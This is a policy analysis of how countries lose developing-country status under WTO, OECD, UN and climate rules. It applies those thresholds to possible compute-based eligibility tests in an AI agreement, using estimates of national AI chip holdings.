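Trade ministers argued about self-designation again at their conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. Goh (2026) reported for Third World Network, in *Push to Dismantle Development at the WTO*, that the United States blamed self-designation for much of the WTO's dysfunction and asked for a "targeted approach", with help and flexibility assessed case by case. In 2019, the United States had wanted the same four criteria to apply in every negotiation, which a 2026 article in Third World Resurgence treats as a past position. A case-by-case system would be easier to tailor to a country's needs, but it would give large economies more influence over which countries receive help and flexibility.

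The European Union raised questions about thresholds and transition periods. Its *EU Submission on WTO Reform*, prepared before the Yaoundé conference, argued that members had never meant the balance of concessions to stay fixed, and pointed to the growth of large G20 economies. India replied at the conference that the WTO's founding agreement protects developing countries' rights and that these countries need room to industrialise. Saudi Arabia, one of the richest members to designate itself as developing, said that special treatment must stay at the core of the rules.

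China also opposed eligibility criteria imposed from outside, six months after it gave up new benefits for itself. It proposed using the Trade Facilitation Agreement as a model for making special treatment more precise. China may have been defending its allies' benefits, but it also has an interest in avoiding a precedent. The South Centre had warned in 2019 that criteria at the WTO could spread to climate negotiations, where China's developing-country status still exempts it from a duty to pay.

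The European Union had proposed a ministerial decision on reform and a work plan for after the conference. Ministers adopted no reform text, and Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) records "no meaningful outcome" from their day of talks on reform. They did adopt a decision on implementing the special treatment provisions in two existing agreements, on food safety and technical standards, but it did not address who may use those provisions.

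Talks then moved back to Geneva, where members appointed ambassadors in June to lead discussions on four subjects. One is development, including whether more advanced countries should get less special treatment, according to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026). By late October, the groups on the other three subjects were discussing members' proposals. The WTO (2026) reported that the ambassador in charge of development was still holding small meetings to identify themes.

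On 26 November, developing and least-developed countries suggested starting with two narrower topics: restrictions on imports during a currency shortage and the valuation of goods at customs. The WTO's *Members consider pragmatic approaches to talks on special and differential treatment* (2026) reports that many members welcomed the idea and plan to continue the talks in the new year. Four days later, the Director-General told members that no area had yet returned to substantive negotiations (WTO, *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial*, 2026). Ministers are not due to meet again until 2028, and even then, ending self-designation would require the consent of the members that use it.

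## Thresholds that end a status automatically

WTO members cannot lose developing-country status against their will, but they can lose particular benefits when an indicator crosses a set threshold. The OECD's list of aid recipients and the United Nations' list of least-developed countries also have numerical rules for leaving. The table lists five such rules, one of which is still a draft.

| What the country loses | Cut-off | Waiting period | Who measures |
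|---|---|---|---|
| Right to subsidise exports (some poorer WTO members) | Income of $1,000 per person, in 1990 dollars | Three years in a row | WTO secretariat |
| Place on the OECD's list of aid recipients | Income per person above the World Bank's high-income line | Three years in a row | World Bank; donors then decide |
| Right to subsidise exports of one product | 3.25% of world trade in that product | Two years in a row | The country itself or the WTO secretariat |
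| Right to subsidise fishing (draft) | 0.8% of the world's marine catch | Three years in a row | UN Food and Agriculture Organization |
| Least-developed status | Two of three tests: income, health and education, vulnerability | Two reviews, three years apart | UN expert committee; governments then decide |

### A $1,000 line for export subsidies

The WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* bans subsidies that depend on exporting. It exempts the developing members in its Annex VII, which covers the least-developed countries and, in paragraph (b), about 20 others by name, including India, Kenya and Pakistan. Under the 1994 text, the named countries lose the exemption when national income per person reaches $1,000. The text did not say whether to adjust that figure for inflation or whether reaching it for a single year was enough. Ministers settled both points in 2001. The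 WTO's *Updating GNP per capita for Members listed in Annex VII(b)* (2013) quotes their decision that a country stays on the list until its income per person reaches $1,000 "in constant 1990 dollars" for three consecutive years. They also agreed to put a country back on the list if its income later fell below that level.

The secretariat calculates and circulates the figures without a vote. In 2017 its figures showed that India had been above $1,000 in 2013, 2014 and 2015. India kept its export subsidies and argued that it had eight years to withdraw them, because the agreement had given other developing countries the same period. The United States, which valued the programmes at more than $7 billion a year, brought a case. A WTO panel ruled in October 2019 that the eight years had started in 1995 for everyone and had run out long ago, so India had no transition period. India appealed, but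 the WTO's appeals body stopped functioning a few weeks later, which left the ruling without legal force.

The rule sets a three-year wait before graduation but provides no transition period afterward. Because income statistics are published late, India found out in 2017 that it had already graduated. WTO procedures from 2001, however, allowed some smaller exporters on the list to cross the income threshold and still use whatever remained of a separate extension.

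### The OECD's list of aid recipients

The OECD's Development Assistance Committee, a group of donor governments, keeps a list of countries where its members' spending counts as official aid, and reviews it every three years. A country comes off the list after three consecutive years above the World Bank's high-income line, which stood at $14,375 per person in September 2026, according to Kenny and Staur in *DAC Chair*. Donors can still help a country that has left the list, but they can no longer count the money towards their aid targets, and some have laws that tie aid budgets to the list.

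According to the OECD's *Draft Vision and Update on Discussions on Country eligibility and ODA graduation* (2026), removing a country from the list requires a consensus among the donors, so a single donor could keep it on. Ritchie and Kenny (2026) say instead, in *Any Change to ODA Eligibility Should Lower the Graduation Criteria*, that a country leaves unless the donors unanimously agree to a delay. The OECD's account is safer to rely on, and under it, crossing the threshold triggers a decision more than an automatic exit.

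The committee can delay a country's removal, as it has done twice for Nauru, a Pacific island of about 12,000 people. The OECD's *DAC List of ODA Recipients* notes that the committee approved Nauru's removal in 2023 but postponed the date to January 2026. RNZ's *Nauru's OECD 'graduation' postponed to 2027* (2025) reports that the committee then postponed it to January 2027, on a proposal from Australia, New Zealand and Austria. Nauru received $38.4 million in aid grants in 2023, or roughly $3,200 per person. Its government argued that income figures fail to reflect the situation of small islands, and cited a UN index that ranks Nauru as the fifth most vulnerable country.

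The difficult cases are nearly all small islands, and larger economies have left the list with less trouble. Chile and Uruguay are among the five most recent graduates, and Guyana and Panama were due for removal in the 2026 review if they stayed above the high-income threshold. Carsten Staur, who chairs the committee, points out that most countries receive very little aid by the time they reach high income.

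The committee responded by giving countries longer notice. Under the OECD's *Strengthened Process for Graduation from the DAC List of ODA Recipients* (2025), the secretariat forecasts which countries will graduate over the next ten years and writes to each one's finance minister nine years before graduation. The country can then draw up a plan for doing without aid and report on its progress three years before it graduates. The new process came too late to apply in full to the reviews of 2026 and 2029.

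The committee is also considering measures other than income. By February 2026 it was leaning towards keeping income as the trigger and adding a few indicators, such as exposure to climate disasters. It asked its partners whether these indicators should have their own thresholds or only inform the donors' decision. A readiness assessment without thresholds would let donors take account of a hurricane or a debt crisis. But the OECD lists reduced predictability as a drawback, and most of the possible indicators have no forecasts, so the committee could not use them to give nine years' notice.

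Ritchie and Kenny doubt that vulnerability can be measured well enough for this purpose. They cite a comparison of four popular indices in which some countries' ranks differ by more than 100 places from one index to another. Two of the four track income closely, so adding them would change little. They also note that Barbados, often named as a country that deserves to return to the list, is less vulnerable than Greece and Latvia on every measure that covers all countries. Their argument is strong against a general vulnerability score but weaker against a narrow indicator such as the share of a government's budget that comes from aid, which would identify the countries that stand to lose the most.

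### Losing a benefit in one sector

A country can be poor overall and still be a competitive exporter of a particular product. The subsidies agreement addresses this with a test of "export competitiveness". A developing country that reaches 3.25 per cent of world trade in a product for two consecutive years must phase out its export subsidies for that product, but keeps its rights for all others. The phase-out period is two years in most cases and eight years for the countries in Annex VII.

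The country can notify the WTO that it has passed the threshold, or any other member can ask the secretariat to calculate whether it has (WTO 2011). Few governments would volunteer to lose a subsidy, so the second route matters more. In 2010 the United States requested a calculation for India's textiles and clothing, which showed that India had passed the threshold. The agreement also defines a "product" as a whole section of the international customs classification. One section covers everything from raw cotton to finished suits, so a country with a large yarn industry could lose its subsidies for clothing too.

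The draft WTO rules on overfishing would use a similar test. Under the 2024 text, a developing country with no more than 0.8 per cent of the world's marine catch (around 640,000 of about 80 million tonnes) is exempt from the ban on subsidies that add to fishing capacity. It loses the exemption after three consecutive years above that share and regains it after three years below. India, which catches several times the threshold amount, mostly from small boats, wanted a 25-year transition for developing countries instead. India objected to the text in July 2024, and members did not adopt the text that year.

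A share of a world total needs no adjustment for inflation, but it depends on what other countries do. A country that lands 600,000 tonnes a year has 0.75 per cent of a world catch of 80 million tonnes. If overfishing elsewhere cut the total to 74 million, the country's share would rise to 0.81 per cent and it would lose the exemption, even though its own catch had not changed.

### Leaving the least-developed category

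The United Nations created the least-developed category in 1971 for poor countries with structural obstacles to growth. A committee of 24 independent experts reviews the list every three years, according to the UN Committee for Development Policy's *Handbook on the Least Developed Country Category* (2024). It uses three tests:

- National income per person.
- A human assets index, which combines six indicators such as child mortality, stunting and literacy.
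- An economic and environmental vulnerability index, which combines eight, including dependence on a few exports, remoteness and the number of people affected by disasters.

To leave the UN's least developed country category, a country must pass two of three tests at two consecutive reviews. Under the 2024 thresholds published by the UN Committee for Development Policy (2025), the tests were an income of at least $1,306 per person, a human assets score of at least 66, and a vulnerability score of no more than 32. São Tomé and Príncipe left in 2024 although its vulnerability score was about 40, above the limit. A country can also qualify on income alone if its income is at least three times the usual threshold, or $3,918. At the 2021 review, it needed only twice the usual threshold.

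The thresholds for joining the least developed country (LDC) category are stricter than those for leaving it. In 2021 a country needed an income per person of $1,018 or less to join and $1,222 or more to leave, according to *The LDC category* (2021), published by the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. On the human assets index, the threshold is 60 or below to join and 66 or above to leave, so a country that scores 63 keeps its current status. A country must agree to join, but it has no formal veto over leaving.

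After the second successful review, the committee recommends graduation, and the UN Economic and Social Council and General Assembly consider the recommendation. A preparatory period follows, usually of three years, though the UN Committee for Development Policy (2024) recommended five for Cambodia, Djibouti and Senegal. Some benefits continue after graduation. The European Union, for example, gives graduates tariff-free access to its market for three more years.

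Laos completed the process on schedule. Its government made graduation a national priority in 2000. It met all three criteria in February 2021, the General Assembly approved its graduation that November, and it left the category on 24 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Laos graduates from LDC status after decades of development progress* (2026). Only eight countries had left before it, and fourteen more were on the way in 2025, according to Fatima's *Graduation Must Be a Springboard, Not a Stumbling Block* (2025).

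Bangladesh was due to leave the least developed country (LDC) category on the same day, after an earlier delay from 2024 to 2026. Less than four weeks before that day, the General Assembly gave it until November 2029 and gave Nepal three more years as well, according to Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026). Bangladesh easily passes every test for graduation. *Bangladesh’s LDC Graduation* (2026), by the Dhaka consultancy LightCastle Partners, gives its income as $2,921 per person against a threshold of $1,346, its human assets score as 79.4 and its vulnerability score as 23.7.

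In 2024, the expert committee considered Bangladesh's difficulties, including the effects of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and saw no need for a further delay. It changed its mind in May 2026 because war in Iran threatened Bangladesh's supply of liquefied natural gas, 78 per cent of which comes from Qatar, and the country's banks were in serious trouble. The committee wants Bangladesh to reform its banks and raise more tax during the extra three years, and has said it will not support another extension. However, none of the three criteria measures banking or taxation, so Bangladesh could ignore the advice and still graduate in 2029.

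Angola's delay had a better basis in the rules. Angola had qualified for graduation on income alone because of oil, but its income then fell. IISD's *ECOSOC Committee for Development Policy Contributes to HLPF 2024* reports that the committee found in 2024 that Angola no longer met the criteria, and said the process could restart once Angola met them again. Without the long preparatory period, Angola would have lost its benefits because of an oil boom that had ended.

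### Indices proposed for the climate regime

The climate convention has no threshold of this kind, though researchers have designed several. In 2005 Michaelowa and co-authors proposed a "graduation index" that combined income per person, as a measure of capacity, with emissions per person, as a measure of responsibility. Developing countries above a certain score would take on emissions targets. An index of this type can be written as

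G = w × (income ÷ benchmark income) + (1 − w) × (emissions ÷ benchmark emissions),

where w is the weight on income and both figures are per person. Suppose the benchmarks are $40,000 and 10 tonnes, the weights are equal, and a country graduates at a score of 1. These are illustrative numbers, not the ones in the 2005 proposal. South Korea, with an income of about $35,000 and emissions of 11 tonnes, scores 0.99 and stays out. If emissions count for 60 per cent of the score instead of 50, it scores 1.01 and graduates. Qatar scores nearly 3 and Mexico about 0.4, so no reasonable change in the weights would affect them. Negotiators would be arguing over the second decimal place on behalf of a handful of countries.

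Multistage schemes divide the move into smaller steps. A poor country would begin with no limit on its emissions. At the first threshold it would have to reduce emissions per unit of economic output, at the second it would have to stop its total emissions from growing, and at the third it would join the rich countries in cutting total emissions. Den Elzen and colleagues in the Netherlands tested versions that scored each country by adding its income per person, in thousands of euros, to its emissions per person, in tonnes. Anyone can check this score, although there is no deep justification for adding euros to tonnes.

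With several steps, a country has less to lose at each one, so it should resist less, but it also has more thresholds to dispute. Governments never adopted any of these schemes. A formula would have moved the Gulf states and Singapore into the group with targets, and the convention's rules required their consent for that.

### One country under three rules

The table follows an invented country for ten years under three rules. The country's income per person hovers around a $10,000 threshold. The first rule applies the threshold every year. The second ends the status only after three years in a row above $10,000, gives three years' notice, and restores the status only if income drops below $9,000. The third works like the first, but the threshold rises by 3 per cent a year to keep up with inflation.

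| Year | Income per person | Fixed threshold | Wait, notice and gap | Rising threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,600 | Developing | Developing | Developing ($10,000) |
| 2 | $10,200 | Full duties | Developing | Developing ($10,300) |
| 3 | $9,700 | Developing | Developing | Developing ($10,600) |
| 4 | $10,300 | Full duties | Developing | Developing ($10,900) |
| 5 | $10,600 | Full duties | Developing | Developing ($11,300) |
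| 6 | $10,900 | Full duties | Developing | Developing ($11,600) |
| 7 | $9,900 | Developing | Under notice | Developing ($11,900) |
| 8 | $11,000 | Full duties | Under notice | Developing ($12,300) |
| 9 | $12,300 | Full duties | Under notice | Developing ($12,700) |
| 10 | $12,800 | Full duties | Full duties | Developing ($13,000) |

Under the first rule the country changes status five times in seven years. If the full duties included licensing data centres, it would have to set up a regulator in year 2, could close it in year 3, and would need it again in year 4. Under the second rule it changes status once, with three years to prepare. The dip to $9,900 in year 7 does not restore the status, because it stays above the lower threshold for regaining it.

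Under the third rule, the country never graduates. Its income rose by a third, but by only about 2 per cent after inflation. A threshold that is not adjusted for inflation would eventually graduate every country, including those that had not become richer. Annex VII(b) avoids this by using 1990 dollars, while the OECD relies on the World Bank to raise the threshold.

An agreement can use a three-year average instead of requiring three consecutive years above the threshold. The invented country's average first passes $10,000 in year 4, two years before the country completes three consecutive years above that level. A consecutive test also restarts after any year below the threshold. If income in year 6 had been $9,990, the country would not have finished its three years until year 10, and its full duties would have begun in year 14 instead of year 10. The same change would have barely affected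 the average. The average is the better choice for drafters who worry about doubtful statistics, because a government gains little by slightly understating one year's income.

A gap between the entry and exit thresholds stops a country from returning too easily. The OECD has no such gap. Donors agreed in 2018 that a country could return to the list after a single year below the high-income line, if it consented, according to Devex's *Donors agree to new rules on untied aid and eligibility*. Returning is therefore faster than leaving, which takes three years. This is generous to countries hit by disasters and does little harm when the benefit is aid, but it would be riskier if the benefit were permission to exceed a limit on AI training.

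Long notice carries a similar risk. Nine years' notice suits a country that is slowly getting richer and needs to replace aid with taxes, but a wealthy state could build some of the world's largest data centres in three years. An AI agreement could give long notice for duties that require new institutions, and little or none for the limits.

### What governments do near a threshold

Governments close to a threshold could slow their growth, falsify their figures or ask for more time. In most of the cases above, they asked for more time. Bangladesh had no need to slow its growth or understate its income, since it could pass every test by a wide margin and still obtain a delay. It also had a lot at stake. LightCastle Partners cite a projection by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, that exports would fall by 28 per cent if the country moved from its present trade terms with the European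 Union to the standard ones for developing countries.

Donors as well as recipients lobby to keep countries on the aid list, because a donor that intends to keep giving wants its money to count as aid. Australia and New Zealand took up Nauru's case, and the United Kingdom secured a pause for Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean that had been high-income for more than three years. The rule that lets countries return to the list also followed a British campaign, after hurricanes had damaged several Caribbean islands. In an AI agreement, a government might similarly argue that a good customer of its country's chip exporters or cloud companies should keep its lighter duties.

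The lobbying is easier to understand if crossing a threshold changes how much help a country gets. Dissanayake and Tahmasebi found in *Some Unpleasant ODA Arithmetic* that aid responds more to arbitrary income classifications than it should. Governments would have less reason to fight over any one threshold if benefits shrank gradually as income rose, although a gradual change would be harder to apply to a duty that a country either has or doesn't, such as admitting inspectors.

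Deliberately slowing growth would be an expensive way to keep most of these benefits, because it would make the whole population poorer. Governments have more reason to stay under a threshold when they can reduce the indicator at little cost. South Korea and Singapore got under the ozone treaty's threshold by replacing CFCs, without shrinking their economies. Similarly, a country close to 3.25 per cent of world trade in a product could steer its exporters towards other goods.

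How easily a government can manipulate a figure depends partly on who produces it. The WTO secretariat can calculate export shares from trade data that a country's partners also report, which makes a false figure easy to spot. National income is harder for outsiders to check, and very small places may have almost no income data. In 2023 the donors postponed their decision on Montserrat for two years because they had no reliable income data, and the territory stayed on the list in the meantime.

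## Tests based on a country's AI compute

An AI agreement could adapt the ozone treaty's test by measuring AI chips per person instead of kilograms of CFCs per person. Countries below a set amount would get the grace period. On mid-2026 figures, China and nearly every other country would qualify, but the United States would not. A test based on a country's share of world compute would exclude both China and the United States.

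### Adding up a country's chips

A regulator would count the chips of each type in a country, multiply each count by that chip's speed relative to an H100, and add the results:

C = (n₁ × p₁) + (n₂ × p₂) + …

Here n is the number of chips of one type and p is that type's speed in H100-equivalents, which corresponds to ozone-depleting potential in the ozone formula. The regulator then divides C by the country's population and compares the result with a threshold, T.

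The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that defines the unit. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets one H100-equivalent at 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. It also expresses this as a "total processing performance" of 15,840 (990 multiplied by 16 bits). Chipmakers already calculate this measure because American export controls use it.

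Two export licences show how to calculate compute per person. In November 2025, the United States allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each (Soliman, 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). Epoch AI, a research institute, counts each chip of that generation as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. If each company bought 35,000 chips, each country would gain about 87,500 H100-equivalents. That is 8 for every 1,000 people in the UAE but only 2.5 in Saudi Arabia, which has three times the population.

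### A third of the American level

The ozone threshold was about a third of what the richest countries used per person in 1986. Applying the same fraction to AI requires an estimate of how much compute the United States has.

In July 2026, Epoch AI counted more than 60 very large data centres in operation or under construction. Together they equalled about 12 million H100s, or 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute, according to Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. That implies a world total of about 44 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The United States therefore has about 32 million H100-equivalents for 345 million people, or 93 per 1,000 people. A third of that gives

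T = 31 H100-equivalents per 1,000 people.

The world total is the least certain of these numbers. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put it at only about 20 million. The two figures are compatible if the lower one covers chips sold up to about the end of 2025, because world capacity has been doubling every seven months (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). If the true total were 30 million, T would fall to 21.

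### Who would qualify

The table applies the threshold to eight countries. The ranges for countries other than the United States and China are rough estimates, and some upper ends assume that companies have delivered chips on schedule.

| State | H100-equivalents, mid-2026 | Per 1,000 people | Would lose the status at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32–34 million | 93–99 | 11 million | Full duties |
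| China | 2.2–6.6 million | 2–5 | 44 million | Developing |
| South Korea | 50,000–650,000 | 1–13 | 1.6 million | Developing |
| Singapore | 20,000–400,000 | 3–67 | 190,000 | Unclear |
| United Arab Emirates | 50,000–350,000 | 5–32 | 340,000 | Probably developing |
| Saudi Arabia | 50,000–300,000 | 1–9 | 1.1 million | Developing |
| India | 100,000–600,000 | 0.1–0.4 | 45 million | Developing |
| Kenya | Under 1,000 | Under 0.02 | 1.8 million | Developing |

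The upper figure for South Korea includes all of the roughly 260,000 chips that Nvidia announced for the country in October 2025. South Korea is unlikely to have them all yet, since the Carnegie Endowment lists it among the American allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. The upper figure for the UAE includes G42's licence, Microsoft's chips there and the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, an OpenAI project in Abu Dhabi that was due to start in 2026. At the upper figure for Singapore, AI chips would use about a quarter of the country's total data-centre power capacity, which is possible but high.

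India's government offers researchers and start-ups about 38,000 AI chips, and the range allows for a larger number that are privately owned. Kenya's figure reflects how little AI computing Africa has. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a University of Oxford study that found data centres suited to advanced AI development in only 32 countries, with almost none in Africa or South America.

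Official figures are hard to add up because governments report different things. The infrastructure review in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives a budget of S$270 million for Singapore's supercomputing centre and the name of a series of machines for India. Neither can be used in the formula without the number and type of chips.

The test excludes so few countries because AI compute is far more concentrated than CFCs were. Even if India installed every AI chip in the world, it would still be just under the threshold. In 1986, the world average for CFCs and halons per person was about a quarter of the level in the richest countries. The world average for AI compute is about 5 H100-equivalents per 1,000 people, or 6 per cent of the American level.

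Negotiators could instead set the threshold relative to the world average. The Montreal Protocol's limit of 0.3 kilograms per person was 1.3 times the average, and the same ratio would put the AI threshold at 7 H100-equivalents per 1,000 people. China, India and Kenya would still qualify. The UAE probably would not, and South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Singapore could fall on either side of the threshold.

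Neither version would identify poor countries. The Carnegie Endowment puts Australia and Italy in the same position as South Korea, so Australia and Italy would count as developing. It also found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. The ozone treaty avoided this problem by using a separate list of developing countries.

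### A share of the world total

A share test measures how much of the world's compute a country has, regardless of its population. Suppose a country lost developing status at 1 per cent, or about 440,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2026. China, with between 5 and 15 per cent, would take on the full duties. South Korea and India would probably stay below the threshold, though the top of each country's estimated range is above it. Saudi Arabia and Kenya would qualify as developing countries under either test.

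Singapore and the UAE could switch categories in the opposite direction. With 300,000 H100-equivalents, Singapore would have 50 per 1,000 people, well above the per-person threshold, but only 0.7 per cent of the world total. Small rich states tend to rank high on any per-person measure of AI. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per person. One large data centre can push a small state over a per-person threshold, but would barely change the average in India.

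The per-person threshold is 31 H100-equivalents per thousand people, and the share threshold is 440,000 H100-equivalents, so the two are equal for a country of about 14 million people. The per-person test is stricter for smaller countries, and the share test is stricter for larger ones. Of the eight countries in the table, only Singapore and the UAE have fewer than 14 million people.

The choice between the tests therefore depends on what the agreement is for. If it aims to share a scarce resource fairly, counting per person makes sense, and China has a good claim to more time. If it aims to prevent anyone from building a dangerous system, population is irrelevant, because China's roughly 4 million H100-equivalents could train the same models if far fewer people lived there.

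### Location, ownership and use

The calculations so far have mostly assigned chips to the country where they are, but they could also go to the country whose companies own them or the country whose developers use them. Even for China, the choice of measure matters a great deal:

- By location, China has about 10 per cent of the compute acquired since 2022.
- By number of chips, it has about 18 per cent, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The gap arises because many of its chips are slower models.
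- By ownership, Chinese companies had just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out what they rent abroad.

The UAE's result depends even more on how compute is measured. G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi that American companies will help to operate, so chips there could belong to American firms and serve customers in other countries. If compute is counted by location, the UAE could lose its developing status because of computers it neither owns nor uses. Counting by ownership would assign much of the world's compute to the United States, wherever the chips are, because five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

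Ownership doesn't settle who has legal authority over a data centre, because the host state, the operator's home state and the users' home state may all claim jurisdiction. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48 per cent of them by investment value. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) covered 47 countries and territories and concluded that neither a company's headquarters nor the site of its operations is enough to show government control.

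Counting compute by who uses it comes closest to measuring who benefits, but it needs the most information. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, which would have to tell a regulator how much each customer used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates use for only five leading developers, partly from power figures and financial filings. Without records from cloud companies, a country could stay below a location-based threshold by renting computing power abroad. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI chips, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that developers don't need an AI computer on site because they can use one remotely.

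The location of chips is still the most practical basis for an eligibility test. Data centers are hard to move, customs officers record imports, and only the host state can let inspectors in. Drafters could reduce the unfairness to a host like the UAE by leaving out chips in facilities that another party has agreed to license and count as its own.

### Data centres that do not exist yet

Announced projects would change the results for several countries. Epoch AI's list of planned clusters includes a campus in Abu Dhabi equal to 20 million H100s by 2030, a 3-gigawatt site in South Korea equal to 5.1 million by 2028, and two Saudi projects totalling 6.6 million by about 2031. If these existed today, the UAE would have 1,800 H100-equivalents per 1,000 people, almost 20 times the American level, and South Korea and Saudi Arabia would also be far over the threshold. A planned site in India equal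 to 1.1 million H100s would add less than 1 per 1,000 people, but it would put India over 1 per cent of today's world total.

Epoch AI describes most of these figures as very rough guesses based on a project's stated power supply and completion date. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced gigawatt-scale projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, but acknowledges that multi-gigawatt projects there may be more likely to fall through than those in the United States or Europe. War is one risk, and in April 2026 Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

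Cheap electricity will not necessarily bring the projects to poorer countries either. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) modelled trade in computing services among 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent, because everyone pays world prices for the hardware. Buyers' doubts about a country's regulation, finance or trustworthiness can easily cancel that advantage.

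It would be safer to count only installed chips than to include announced data centres, because a country could otherwise lose its developing-country status over a data centre that nobody built. But a country could then go from well below the threshold to far above it between reviews. The agreement could address this by requiring parties to report large sites when construction starts, so that the full duties could begin on the day a site opens.

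### Hidden chips

Outside researchers can't see every data centre. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data as lower bounds. Military clusters are even harder to count, since governments have reason to hide their location and size.

Customs records help because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most chips are recorded when they cross a border, including those that end up in a military building. Epoch AI uses these records to estimate national shares of AI compute. Comparing two countries' records can also expose smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million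 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total.

Counting chips as they cross borders misses those a country makes for itself. For now this is a limited problem that mainly concerns China. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

How much hidden compute matters depends on the test and the size of the country. Another 1.6 million H100-equivalents in China would add about 1 per 1,000 people, leaving the country far below the threshold of 31. In the UAE, 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents would add 9 per 1,000 and could decide the result. A per-person test therefore needs its most accurate data on small states. Under a share test, the same 100,000 would be less than a quarter of 1 per cent of the world total.

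Inspectors could also check where individual chips are. American officials are increasingly interested in using these checks to detect smuggling, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). But they can only confirm a chip's location, and a regulator would still need to know who owns or uses it.

### A threshold that goes out of date

A threshold set at a fixed number of H100-equivalents would quickly become outdated. The chips in leading AI supercomputers have been getting about 1.6 times faster each year, and companies are also buying more of them. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If total capacity grew at that rate, the world average would rise from 5 H100-equivalents per 1,000 people to 31 in about two years, and an average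 country would then reach a threshold meant to separate the leader from everyone else.

The ozone treaty could keep its threshold of 0.3 kilograms per person for decades because countries were phasing out the chemicals. A compute threshold in an AI agreement would last longer if the agreement slowed the growth of compute, but not if it limited only the largest training runs.

Negotiators could recalculate T each year as a third of the current American level. If American compute grew 2.5 times a year, T would be about 190 by mid-2028 and 1,200 by mid-2030. South Korea's planned 3-gigawatt site would give it about 100 per 1,000 people in 2028, three times the fixed threshold but half the moving one. The UAE's planned campus would put it above both. The drawback of a moving threshold is that a country could build enormous data centres and still count as developing because the United States had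 built more.

H100-equivalents also become a less accurate measure of AI capacity over time. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing speed grew 2.6 times. Memory and the links between chips matter more for running models than for training them, and H100-equivalents measure neither. A country could therefore become much better at using AI without a matching rise in its score.

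### The American AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, a short-lived export control that sorted countries and gave many of them a numerical limit on advanced AI chips. Countries outside the favoured group, many of them poor, faced tighter limits, which is the opposite of what a developing-country provision would do.

The rule divided the world into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, which could buy chips almost freely. The list in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) includes South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, but only 10 of the European Union's 27 members. The bottom tier was China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, which faced a near-total ban. All other countries were in the middle tier, so Singapore and the six Gulf states had the same status as India, Kenya, Switzerland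 and Poland.

Each middle-tier country could import chips with a total processing performance of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. A government could double this by giving the United States security assurances. There were several ways around the limit:

- Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards it.
- An approved company could build up about 320,000 H100s in one middle-tier country by the end of 2027.
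- Approved cloud companies from the top tier could put up to 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

The basic limit did not depend on population. Fifty thousand H100s is 8 per 1,000 people in Singapore but 0.03 per 1,000 in India. The tiers also did not follow wealth or existing compute. South Korea had few AI chips but was in the top tier as an ally, while Singapore, which is richer, was not in that tier.

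Critics argued that the rule would drive away the countries it limited. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that it could help China build a rival set of AI technologies and would hurt countries that had planned on more computing power, including Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* suggested that total chip shipments might not fall much, because companies could build more in top-tier countries or leave the work to big American cloud firms operating overseas. Both predictions went largely untested because in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The country list was still in the published regulations in late July.

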